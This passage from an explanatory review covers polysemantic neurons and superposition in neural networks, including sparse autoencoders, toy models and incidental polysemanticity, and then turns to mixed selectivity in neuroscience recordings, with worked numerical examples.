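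The result is a "dog" latent that does not activate on terriers. Its top examples are all dogs and its specificity is perfect, but its sensitivity has a gap that its label doesn't reveal. The terrier latent now also carries the general information about dogs. That is harmless here because terriers are dogs, but the two features need not be so closely related. If the general feature were "begins with the letter s" and the special case were the word "short", a single latent would carry both a fact about spelling and a meaning. Arora and colleagues argue that splitting and absorption make latents polysemantic, and give this as one of their reasons for returning to neurons. Whether splitting makes latents polysemantic depends on how finely features are defined, since a latent for terriers is only a narrower unit than one for dogs.

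Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model can be used to check latents against known units, which is rarely possible. The output of each layer they studied is exactly a sum of eight directions out of 8,192, one for each active neuron. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer's output, matching the layer with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. It reproduced the output with an error of only about 4%, but the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest latent averaged 0.465, an angle of about 62 degrees. A transcoder, a similar network trained to predict the layer's output from its input, did better, averaging 0.709, or about 45 degrees. The autoencoder therefore reconstructed the layer's output accurately without finding most of its units, even though those units were sparse and people could interpret them.

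## Polysemanticity is not superposition

Calling a neuron polysemantic describes what it responds to, but not why. The most popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more features to store than neurons has to let features overlap. This explanation is so familiar that people often say "superposition" when they mean polysemanticity. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* says that many researchers and grantmakers treat the two as one concept, which sometimes leads to confused research proposals. It quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda, which says that superposition implies polysemanticity but not the other way round.

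### Overlap and recoverability

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions, which Shi and colleagues adopt in their survey. Each feature has a direction w, and a layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature. A set of features is in superposition if

- every feature's direction has a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature in the set (interference), and
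- a single decoder, meaning a rule for working out the features from the activations, reads back every feature with R² ≥ 1 − ε (recoverability).

Here ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses, and

R² = 1 − (average squared error in reading the feature) / (variance of the feature)

An R² of 1 means the feature is read perfectly, and 0 means the reading is no better than always guessing the average. The dot product of two directions is zero exactly when they are at right angles. If they aren't, reading one feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction also picks up some of the other. The recoverability condition rules out features that overlap so much that the layer hasn't really stored them.

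Neither condition involves neurons. If we rotate all the feature directions together, every dot product between them stays the same, but what each neuron responds to can change completely.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two unrelated features, cats and cars, along the neuron axes, so w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). An image with cat at 0.8 and car at 0.3 now produces activations of 0.35 and 0.78. Both neurons depend on both features, so both are polysemantic on the influence criterion. But the directions are still at right angles, so the dot product of the activations with w₁ is exactly 0.8 and with w₂ exactly 0.3. The features don't interfere, so there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to show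 why a definition of superposition should refer to directions rather than neurons.

The example works only if no ReLU follows. A car at 0.8 with no cat gives the first neuron −0.57, which a ReLU would turn into 0. The activations would then be (0, 0.57), the same as for a cat and a car both at 0.4, so no decoder could tell the two images apart. The lack of a ReLU matters because *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) typically reserves the word "neuron" for axes that something like a ReLU makes special. In that usage, a layer that we can rotate freely has no neurons that could be polysemantic.

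The example works if the neurons have a positive bias. With a bias of 1, each neuron's total never falls below 0.29 for features between 0 and 1, so ReLU changes nothing and both features remain readable. However, the neurons then never switch off, which makes the nonlinear function useless.

For ReLU neurons that are silent when no feature is present, polysemanticity usually does involve overlap. Suppose a cat alone and a car alone each activate the same neuron. That neuron adds a positive term to the dot product of the two activation patterns, and no other neuron can cancel it because ReLU activations are never negative, so the patterns can't be orthogonal.

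Even then, the layer may still have enough dimensions for all its features. Suppose two features have directions w₁ = (1, 0.5) and w₂ = (0.5, 1), so that each activates both neurons. If the activations are a₁ and a₂, the strength of the first feature is exactly (4a₁ − 2a₂)/3, and a similar formula gives the second. This pair meets both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions but fails Elhage and colleagues' test for superposition, which requires some feature's direction to be a weighted sum of the others'. (They state this as a requirement that the matrix of dot products not be invertible.) The requirement is always met when features outnumber dimensions. Shi and colleagues measure this difference separately with the packing degree, which is the largest number of readable overlapping features per dimension. It is 1 for this pair, and only a value above 1 shows that a layer holds more features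 than it has dimensions.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other are in superposition on either test. One choice is w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. A simple decoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction and applies ReLU to the results:

| Features fully present | Activations | Features read back |
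|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The decoder recovers a feature perfectly when it is active alone, because the interference on the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When two features are active, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, so no decoder could distinguish them from an empty input.

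Whether the features count as recoverable therefore depends on how often they occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, this decoder's R² is about 0.995. If each is present in half of them, R² falls to 0.25, and even the best possible decoder would reach only 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, the same three directions are in superposition when the features are rare but not when they are common.

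Scherlis and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They call this the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum includes the feature itself. Here each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, which is the number of dimensions and the largest possible total. Two features in opposite directions along one axis have a capacity of 1/2 each, and five spread evenly around a circle have 2/5 each. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, so cats and cars each have a capacity of 1 before and after the 45-degree turn.

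With three features and two neurons, at least one neuron must depend on two or more features, whichever way the triangle is turned. This is why Nanda's glossary counts superposition as sufficient for polysemanticity. But if "polysemantic" requires unrelated features, superposition can occur without polysemanticity. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress and then reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a piece of Wikipedia text. In a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions, the directions for the months formed a circle, and the direction for "Christmas" lined up with that for "December". Because these words tend to occur together, their overlap helped the network reconstruct them, whereas overlap in the triangle only does harm. A neuron that responded to both words would be a product of superposition, but few people would call it polysemantic.

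### Why rare features share dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers, then reconstruct the features with a ReLU decoder like the one above, plus a bias. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs and dropped the least important. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

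A calculation by Shi and colleagues shows why rarity matters. Suppose two features must share one dimension, and each is independently present at strength 1 with probability p. A network that stores one feature and always reads the other as absent has an average squared error of p. A network that stores them in opposite directions errs only when both are present, because they cancel and it misses both. Its average error is 2p². At p = 0.01 these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002, so storing both features makes the error 50 times smaller. Dropping a feature is better only when p exceeds one half. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the comparison to a toy model with many dimensions. It starts with a layer full of features at right angles and adds one more feature opposite an existing one. For rare, independent features, the benefit is proportional to p and the harm to p², so a code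 without superposition is never the best one.

This requires the decoder's ReLU, because no linear decoder can get an R² above 1/2 for either feature, however rare the features are. A researcher who tested for a feature with a linear readout might wrongly conclude that the layer didn't store it.

The two numbers in the five-feature network don't pass through a ReLU of their own, so this experiment demonstrates superposition but provides little evidence about neurons. However, Elhage and colleagues also report that both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form in their toy models. Scherlis and colleagues derived the mix of the two mathematically for a network whose neurons square their inputs. The most important features each get a full dimension, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important aren't represented. The size of the middle group depends on kurtosis, a measure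 of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve.

If a feature is present with probability p, and when present has a fixed size and is equally likely to be positive or negative, its kurtosis is 1/p. Such features never share a dimension if they are present at least a third of the time. If they are present 20% of the time, the features that share are those with between 50% and 100% of the importance needed for a full dimension. At 1%, the range widens to between about 2% and 100%, so sharing becomes the norm.

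These calculations describe the best solution, which training may not find. In one of Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, networks became *more* polysemantic as features became more frequent, contrary to the calculations. The researchers also describe networks becoming more polysemantic as features became rarer, as expected, but for a different reason. When features were rarer, the neurons' biases decayed further before the error started to fall, and the network settled into a less monosemantic solution. How polysemantic a network becomes can therefore depend on the course of training as well as on how much room the network has for features.

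### Sharing by accident

Lecomte and colleagues describe how features can come to share a neuron even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. They do so in a preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, and a workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, whose subtitle uses "mixed selectivity" for the same phenomenon. Weights start out random, so by chance one neuron will respond slightly more strongly than the rest to a given feature. If training also favours having few active neurons, this neuron's advantage grows until it alone represents the feature. The same neuron can start with the advantage for two features and end up representing both.

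The report shows this in a network that has to reproduce its input, with one feature present at a time. A penalty pushes every weight towards zero with equal strength, while the benefit of representing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its size. Weights above a certain size therefore grow and smaller ones shrink towards zero, until each feature has only one large weight.

Whether two features keep sharing a leading neuron depends on the signs of their weights. If the signs match, each feature wrongly produces a positive output for the other. Training then shrinks one or both weights until the neuron is left with at most one of the two features. If the signs differ, the wrong output is negative, and the ReLU at the output sets it to zero. The sharing then doesn't increase the loss, so it persists.

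With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting with the same leading neuron. For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this gives 4,950/1,000, or about 5 colliding pairs. About half should have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons after training is about 2.5. The general formula is roughly n²/(4m), which the report found fairly accurate in tests with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons when there are 256 neurons, and still predicts 4 when there are 4,096, which is 16 times the number of features.

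These shared neurons also meet both conditions for superposition. The two features point in opposite directions along one axis, so they overlap as much as possible, and the decoder can recover both as long as they never occur together. Each has a capacity of 1/2, as does each feature in an opposite pair in Elhage and colleagues' crowded networks. But here there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Incidental polysemanticity is therefore a counterexample to the claim that networks share neurons because they have to, but not to the claim that polysemantic neurons come from overlapping directions. The rotation is the counterexample to that second claim.

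A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that real features sometimes occur together. When two features that share a neuron are both present, they cancel, and the network misses both. Training should therefore move them to separate neurons. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero if features co-occurred often enough and training lasted long enough. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features co-occur very rarely, so the early lead should usually decide the outcome, though it would be good to measure this.

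The reply seems reasonable for rare features. If two independent features each appear in 1% of inputs, they occur together in one of every 10,000 inputs, and the average penalty for sharing is only 0.0002 per input. The reply is much weaker for features such as wheels and trees, which are unrelated but often appear in the same photograph. In either case, a small penalty can still matter over long training if nothing opposes it, so an experiment is needed to settle the question, and the exchange doesn't cite one.

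The model also differs from ordinary networks in two ways. First, its hidden neurons can have negative activations, unlike ReLU neurons, and this lets one neuron represent two features without confusing them. The report suggests that two features could also share a positive activation if they never occur in the same context and other neurons indicate the context. Second, the model relies on an explicit penalty for activity, which the report acknowledges is uncommon in practice, though the workshop paper finds that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity.

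How to remove polysemanticity depends on its cause. If the problem is a shortage of neurons, having as many neurons as features could solve it. But accidental collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features, or about 10,000 neurons for 100 features. The report proposes a remedy that needs fewer neurons: duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training. The copies might then represent one feature each.

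### Sharing as protection against noise

Marshall and Kirchner give a reason sharing could be useful even without a shortage of neurons. Many networks train with dropout, which sets a random fraction of the neurons to zero at each step. If only one neuron stores a feature, dropout sometimes erases it. The network can prevent this by storing features redundantly, so the remaining neurons contain enough information to recover what is missing.

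Redundancy can lead to polysemantic neurons, as an invented example shows. Neuron A outputs 1 if there is a cat and −1 if there isn't, and neuron B does the same for cars. With only these two neurons, a feature is lost if dropout erases its neuron. A third neuron, C, which outputs A + B and is therefore polysemantic, prevents this. If A is erased, it outputs 0, which it never does otherwise, so later layers can detect the loss and recover A's value as C − B. B can be recovered in the same way, and if C is erased, A and B still represent both features. Three neurons are thus enough to protect two features against the loss of any one neuron. With only monosemantic neurons, this would take four, two for each feature.

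Noise therefore favours representing each feature in more than one neuron. When neurons are limited, this redundancy favours using each neuron for several features. With plenty of neurons, a network could instead keep spare copies of monosemantic ones.

Marshall and Kirchner calculate that the advantage of redundancy grows with depth. If every layer loses 20% of its neurons and the code has no redundancy, about 11% of the original capacity remains after ten layers. With ideal error correction, a network can carry 80% of a layer's capacity through all ten. In their experiments with an image network, more dropout generally concentrated the variation in a layer's activations into fewer directions, which is a sign of redundancy. This supports the claim that noise leads to redundancy. But they didn't count how many features each neuron represented, so only their theoretical argument supports the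 claim that redundancy leads to polysemantic neurons.

### Which cause matters most in trained networks

Shi and colleagues state that nobody has measured how much rotation, noise and a shortage of dimensions each contribute to a trained model's polysemanticity. Bereska and Gavves list the same three explanations and adopt the shortage as a working hypothesis. The toy models show that a shortage *can* produce sharing, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results generalise to real networks.

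Some indirect evidence supports the shortage explanation. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Kong and others (2026), who split neurons into several, each with fewer connections, while keeping the total number of nonzero weights fixed. On logical tasks, polysemanticity scores fell and accuracy rose, with the largest gains where neurons had the most features to represent. Having more neurons should also make accidental collisions rarer, so the fall in polysemanticity alone doesn't favour either explanation. The gain in accuracy fits shortage better, because the collisions that survive training in Lecomte and colleagues' model don't hurt performance, so removing them shouldn't improve it.

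The mix also seems to differ between layers. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues found that early layers of language models tend to store many features in superposition, while middle layers include neurons dedicated to high-level features. This would be consistent with a shortage of neurons if early layers have more features to store. But some apparent mixing may have none of these causes. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* points out that earlier studies of superposition did not check whether the inputs that activated a neuron shared a word, such as "bank".

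Researchers could in principle train the same network at many widths to distinguish sharing caused by a shortage of neurons from accidental sharing. Sharing caused only by a shortage should disappear once there are as many neurons as features, while accidental sharing should fall gradually, in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. Jermyn and colleagues could look for such a pattern because they had chosen the features, and they found that the fraction of monosemantic neurons peaked at one neuron per feature. For a network trained on real text or images, there is no agreed count of features, so it is unclear where to look for the peak.

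## Mixed selectivity in neuroscience

Neuroscientists who record from trained animals usually have an agreed list of features, because they choose the task variables themselves. For example, a monkey might see one of four pictures and follow one of two rules while researchers record how a cell's firing rate changes with the picture and the rule. A cell has pure selectivity if its firing rate depends on only one of these variables. In the broadest sense of the term, a cell has mixed selectivity if its rate depends on two or more.

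### Three cells and four conditions

Suppose an experiment has two variables, a tone (A) and a light (B), and each can be off (0) or on (1). The table gives the average firing rates of three invented cells, in spikes per second.

| Cell | Neither (A0B0) | Light only (A0B1) | Tone only (A1B0) | Both (A1B1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
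| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 40 | 20 |

In the pure cell, the tone adds 10 whether or not the light is on. In the linear mixed cell, the tone adds 10, the light adds 5, and the two together add 15. The nonlinear mixed cell responds to the tone alone and to the light alone in the same way as the linear one. Adding up these separate effects predicts a rate of 20 for both together, but the cell fires at 40. The interaction measures the surplus:

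interaction = r(A1B1) − r(A1B0) − r(A0B1) + r(A0B0) = 40 − 15 − 10 + 5 = 20

A cell can have an interaction without responding to either variable on average. If the four rates are 5, 15, 15 and 5, the interaction is −20, but the average rate is 10 with or without the tone and 10 with or without the light. Someone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that neither variable affects the cell.

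Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, show how the same simple circuit can produce different kinds of selectivity. Two input currents each carry one variable, and the cell fires only if their total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the tone and the light each supply 10 units of current, and the firing rate equals the excess over the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the rates for neither stimulus, the tone alone, the light alone and both together are 0, 10, 10 and 20, which is linear mixing. With a threshold of 12, they are 0, 0, 0 and 8, which is nonlinear mixing. So a cell can mix its inputs linearly only while they keep it on the straight part of its response curve.

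### What different authors mean by the term

In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) call a neuron's selectivity mixed if more than one experimenter-defined parameter modulates its activity. Tye and colleagues require the cell's activity to be consistent and the variables to be statistically independent. Consistency rules out cells whose firing rates merely vary from trial to trial. Independence matters because a cell that responds to only one of two correlated variables can seem to respond to both, just as a detector for car windows can seem to respond to wheels.

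An experimenter can make the tone and the light independent by presenting all four combinations equally often, and the two definitions then give the same result. They can give different results when the variables depend on the animal's behavior. A rat exploring a box might run faster in the middle than along the walls, so a cell that responds only to position would also fire differently at different speeds.

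Both definitions include linear mixing, but some papers use "mixed selectivity" more narrowly. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) introduces it as a response to combinations of variables that can't be predicted from the responses to individual variables. That describes only the nonlinear kind, although the paper also discusses "linear mixed selectivity" a page later. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) explicitly uses "mixed selectivity" for the nonlinear kind. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) classifies linear mixing as pure selectivity, so the second cell in the table is mixed in some papers and pure in this one.

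Mixed selectivity can also refer to a property of a population rather than of single cells. A 2025 article, *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*, describes it as a population's ability to encode independent sources of information at the same time. A population in which half the cells responded only to the tone and half only to the light would qualify, even though no single cell responded to both.

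Authors also disagree about how to classify cells that respond to just one combination of properties. Taylor and Xu (2024), in *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*, define nonlinear mixed selectivity as any interaction between two variables. A grandmother cell fits this definition because it responds to a conjunction of properties and to none of them alone. Vaccari and colleagues instead treat the best-known human example, a neuron that responds to the actress Jennifer Aniston, as a rare cell that is highly selective for a single feature. The disagreement is about whether to describe the person as one value or as a combination of several.

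### The choice of variables and scales

The same difficulty arises in ordinary experiments. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size of a reward and its probability, but could also be described as responding only to the value of an action. Suppose a reward can be 2 or 4 drops of juice with a probability of 0.25 or 0.75, and a cell's firing rate is ten times the expected number of drops. Its rates at the two probabilities are 5 and 15 for the small reward and 10 and 30 for the large one. The interaction between size and probability is 30 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 10, so the cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity for size and probability, but pure selectivity for expected value.

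Tye and colleagues' example of linear mixing, a neuron that responds to both emailed and spoken praise, has the same ambiguity. The neuron mixes two variables if one is whether there is written praise and the other is whether there is spoken praise. But if the variables are the content of a message and whether it is written or spoken, the neuron could depend only on the content.

Vaccari and colleagues suspect that the meaning of variables biases how researchers classify cells. A cell that encodes position seems purely selective, even though position consists of two coordinates, because both coordinates are the same kind of thing. A cell that encodes position and context seems mixed because these are different kinds of thing. Vaccari and colleagues call for formal definitions of "feature" and "variable" but don't offer any.

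Whether mixing counts as nonlinear can also depend on the scale used to measure the response. In parts of the parietal cortex, the direction of gaze multiplies a cell's response to a visual stimulus, and Vaccari and colleagues suggest thinking of this as nonlinear mixing. Firing rates of 5, 10, 15 and 30 spikes per second would fit the pattern, with one variable doubling the rate and the other tripling it. The interaction is 10 spikes per second, but it disappears if we take logarithms first, because multiplication becomes addition. Spikes per second seem the better scale for studying what a downstream cell could do by adding up firing rates, but the definitions don't specify which scale to use.

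### Deciding from noisy recordings

Real firing rates vary between repetitions of the same condition, so researchers have to estimate the interaction. One method is to fit a regression:

rate = β₀ + β₁A + β₂B + β₃AB + noise

For the nonlinear cell in the table, the coefficients are 5, 10, 5 and 20. The last is the interaction, and the test is whether it differs reliably from zero. Analysis of variance is a similar test that compares differences between the conditions' averages with the scatter among repeated trials.

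Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, use a typical rule to classify cells. A cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity if the interaction between the two variables is significant at the 5% level. If it isn't, the cell has linear mixed selectivity when both variables have significant effects, and classic (pure) selectivity when only one does.

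A cell's classification can therefore change with the number of trials. With n trials in each of the four conditions and a trial-to-trial standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√n. Suppose σ and the true interaction are both 8 spikes per second. With 9 trials per condition, the standard error is 5.3, so a typical estimate is only 1.5 standard errors from zero and misses the usual cutoff of about 2. With 25 trials, it is 2.5 standard errors from zero and passes. With 400 trials, even an interaction of 2 spikes per second would usually pass, though it would hardly change the cell's response.

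A neuron is therefore labeled "pure" or "linear mixed" partly because the test did not detect an interaction. Few cells are likely to have an interaction of exactly zero, so with enough trials nearly all might count as nonlinear mixed. Vaccari and colleagues also warn that some apparently selective neurons may be mixed neurons tested with too few variables. Comparing cells or brain regions requires the size of the interaction as well as its statistical significance.

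### The argument from dimension

Theorists are interested in nonlinear mixing mainly because of what it allows a downstream cell to compute. They usually assume that this cell is a linear readout, which takes a weighted sum of firing rates and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold. Each condition is a point in a space with one axis per recorded cell. If every cell is pure or linear mixed, every interaction is zero, so for each cell

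r(A0B0) + r(A1B1) = r(A0B1) + r(A1B0)

This makes the four points the corners of a parallelogram. They lie on a plane however many cells there are.

Now suppose the readout has to respond to the tone or the light but not to both, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Its weighted sum obeys the same equation as the individual cells. The sums for "tone only" and "light only" must each exceed the threshold θ, so together they exceed 2θ. The sums for "neither" and "both" must not exceed θ, so together they are at most 2θ. But the equation makes the two totals equal, so no choice of weights can produce this function.

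Adding one cell that fires only when both are present solves the problem. Its rate is the product AB, and the readout can compute

A + B − 2AB

This is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four conditions, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer. The added cell doesn't have to be silent in the other conditions. The nonlinear cell in the table, with rate r, also works, because 0.5 + 2A + 1.5B − 0.1r gives the same four values. The new cell lifts one corner of the parallelogram out of the plane, so the four points form a tetrahedron.

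Miller and Fusi (2013) describe a version closer to real experiments, in which two cue pictures each have a partner and the readout must respond only to the correct pairs. The readout can't do this using only cells that encode the pictures separately, but it can with one more cell that distinguishes the two partners only after one of the cues.

There are 16 ways to sort four conditions into "respond" and "don't respond". A linear readout can perform 14 of them when the points form a parallelogram and all 16 when they form a tetrahedron. This advantage grows quickly with the size of the task. Fusi and colleagues consider two variables with k values each, which makes k² conditions. They count the distance from the origin as a dimension, so the parallelogram has 3 dimensions and the tetrahedron has 4. Pure cells can produce at most 2k − 1 dimensions, or 19 when each variable has ten values,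 while nonlinear mixed cells can produce k², or 100.

To reach the maximum, the cells also have to mix the variables in different ways. A hundred cells that all fire for the same combination together add only one dimension. With four values per variable, pure cells provide up to 7 of the 16 dimensions, and filling the other nine takes at least nine cells with different interactions. Kaufman and colleagues point out that the dimension of a population, unlike the classification of a single cell, doesn't depend on how the experimenter describes the variables. It does depend on how the experimenter groups trials into conditions. Fusi and colleagues discuss a reaching task with 27 target positions. If cells respond in almost the same way to each set of three neighbouring angles, the highest possible dimension is about 9 rather than 27.

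The argument's weakest point is its assumption that downstream cells are linear readouts. The branches of a real neuron can combine inputs nonlinearly, so one cell might compute XOR from purely selective inputs. Fusi and colleagues defend the assumption as conservative because even very simple circuits can compute a weighted sum and a threshold. A downstream circuit with an intermediate layer could also solve the problem, but some cells in that layer would have nonlinear mixed selectivity. Tye and colleagues trace this idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early artificial network whose intermediate units received random combinations of the inputs.

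### Recordings from the prefrontal cortex

The best-known evidence comes from Rigotti and others (2013), whom Vaccari and colleagues credit with coining the term. Rigotti's team analysed recordings of 237 cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for flexible behaviour. Two monkeys saw two objects in succession and had to remember the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then judged whether a new sequence matched the old one (recognition). In others, they saw three objects on the screen and had to look at the two they remembered in the right order (recall). There were 24 conditions, since the first object was one of four, the second was one of the remaining three, and there were two tasks.

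Many of the cells had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mainly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after a certain first object.

To test whether such responses carry information that ordinary selectivity does not, the researchers added noise to remove each cell's average preference for a variable. The noise made the cell's average rate equal across the variable's values but kept the differences between individual conditions. Each cell then resembled the one with rates of 5, 15, 15 and 5, which shows no average preference for either variable. A decoder could still identify the variable's value from the population's activity. When it decoded the type of task, its accuracy began at chance and rose during the trial as the monkey had more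 to remember.

Rigotti's team estimated dimension by counting the ways a linear readout could sort the conditions into two groups and taking the base-2 logarithm of that count. There are 2²⁴ (about 17 million) ways to sort 24 conditions, so the highest possible estimate is 24. The estimate reached this maximum while the monkeys were remembering both objects. For simulated cells with pure selectivity, it was below eight.

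The maximum partly depends on an extrapolation. To study populations larger than 237 cells, the team made artificial cells by shuffling the object labels of recorded ones. They checked that this did not add artificial dimensions to the data, but the estimate still assumes the region contains cells with these shuffled preferences. The team also combined cells recorded at different times, which leaves out fluctuations that cells share, though they found little sign that this affected decoding.

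They then compared correct and error trials in the recall task, which had 12 conditions, using the 121 cells with enough errors. The estimated dimension was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The monkeys had apparently not forgotten the objects, because a decoder could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones. The difference in dimension remained significant after the linear part of each cell's response was removed, but became negligible after the nonlinear part was removed.

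This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing changes when monkeys make mistakes, but it doesn't show that the change causes the mistakes. A lapse of attention could disturb the mixing and the behaviour separately. Rigotti's team suggest that signals irrelevant to the task may have disrupted the mixing on the error trials.

In a related experiment, mice had to combine an earlier cue with a later one to find the rewarded direction, which is an XOR problem. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* compares correct and incorrect trials with identical cues. In the retrosplenial cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, the average cell carried 86% less information about the rewarded direction when the mouse chose wrongly. The difference was smaller in the primary visual cortex and one other area. The mouse needed this information to choose correctly, so this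 reduction is more plausibly linked to behaviour than a fall in overall dimension is.

Dang and colleagues found no such drop. Their two monkeys saw a white square and, three seconds later, a second one. They had to look at the second square if it was in a different place from the first, and otherwise keep their gaze still. The researchers tested whether a cell's preference for certain locations depended on whether the square came first or second. The average strength of this dependence was almost identical on correct and incorrect trials, in both the prefrontal and the parietal cortex.

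This is weaker evidence against Rigotti's result than it may seem. The measure of strength was the F-ratio, which averages about 1 when there is no interaction. The prefrontal averages were 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on errors, so there was almost no interaction on correct trials that could have weakened on errors. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that the low overall level could have hidden a decline. The monkeys also had to compare two locations, whereas the analysis measured how the response to one location changed with its place in the sequence.

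### How common it is across the cortex

By Dang and colleagues' rule, 35 of 404 prefrontal cells (8.7%) and 29 of 654 parietal cells (4.4%) had nonlinear mixed selectivity. A test at the 5% level should produce about 20 false positives among 404 cells and 33 among 654. The prefrontal count is clearly above chance, but perhaps only about 15 of those cells are true positives. The parietal count is no higher than expected if no cell had an interaction. The difference between the regions persisted when the researchers matched them for overall selectivity (8.6% of prefrontal cells and 6.6% of parietal cells).

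Nonlinear mixing also grew during a session, especially in the prefrontal cortex, where the average F-ratio rose from 0.99 to 1.15. Over the same period, the monkeys were learning that a second square in one particular place was usually not a match. The increase came mostly from cells that became selective for the second square's location. This fits the idea that nonlinear mixing reflects the current task's demands, though the evidence is only correlational.

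These percentages seem hard to reconcile with Johnston and colleagues' statement that brains almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. Part of the explanation is that "to some degree" includes interactions too small to be significant in a cell with a few dozen trials. A region's percentage also depends on the task, the test and the variables compared. When Dang and colleagues compared responses to the first square with activity during the delay, the prefrontal figure rose to 11.5%, but for location and reward it was near chance.

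Better statistical methods can also increase the number of mixed cells found. Kaufman and colleagues describe recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a region that helps animals navigate and whose cells respond to position, head direction and running speed. Using a model that made fewer assumptions about the shape of the tuning, researchers found many more mixed cells than earlier work had reported, as well as cells that responded to only one variable. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* similarly reports both purely selective and mixed cells in the prefrontal cortex during a number-comparison task.

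Tye and colleagues expect pure selectivity mainly where signals enter the sensory systems and where they leave the motor systems. But studies of the visual system suggest that mixing begins early. If separate groups of cells processed colour and form in the first visual areas of the cortex, as an influential older view held, cells selective for colour should tend not to be selective for orientation. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (Rentzeperis, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews several studies that found no such negative relationship. These findings support mixed selectivity in the broad sense but don't show whether the mixing is linear.

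Researchers can rarely record single cells in people, so Taylor and Xu used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow across small volumes of brain called voxels. Thirteen participants saw pictures from eight categories while performing one of two tasks, looking for an exact repetition or looking for a picture from the wrong category. Taylor and Xu found moderate but significant interactions between category and task in visual areas along both the lower (ventral) and upper (dorsal) pathways. Changing the task shifted or rotated the whole pattern of responses in ventral areas while preserving which categories were similar, but in dorsal areas it changed those similarities.

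A voxel contains many cells, so these results are weak evidence of how common mixed cells are. If half the cells in a voxel responded only to category and half only to task, the voxel would show linear mixing even though no cell did. An interaction is more informative because adding up pure and linear mixed cells can't produce one, at least if the signal is proportional to their activity. But fMRI can detect nonlinear mixing only where cells with similar interactions lie close together.

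Mixed selectivity can also occur within distinct groups of cells. Vaccari and colleagues describe recordings from the parietal cortex of a person with tetraplegia who attempted or imagined moving the hand or shoulder. Different groups of cells represented the two body parts, but within each group, information about the side of the body and whether the movement was attempted or imagined was randomly distributed. Vaccari and colleagues associate mixed selectivity with populations that do not divide into categories of cells. Kaufman and colleagues instead treat whether cells have mixed selectivity and whether they form categories as separate questions. They cite recordings from the frontal cortex of rats in which cells formed clear clusters, yet every task variable could be decoded from every cluster.

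### Reliability and its price in neurons

Johnston and colleagues give a different reason for nonlinear mixing that applies even if no downstream cell needs to compute anything like XOR. They compare how well codes withstand noise at equal energy, measuring energy as the sum of the squared firing rates.

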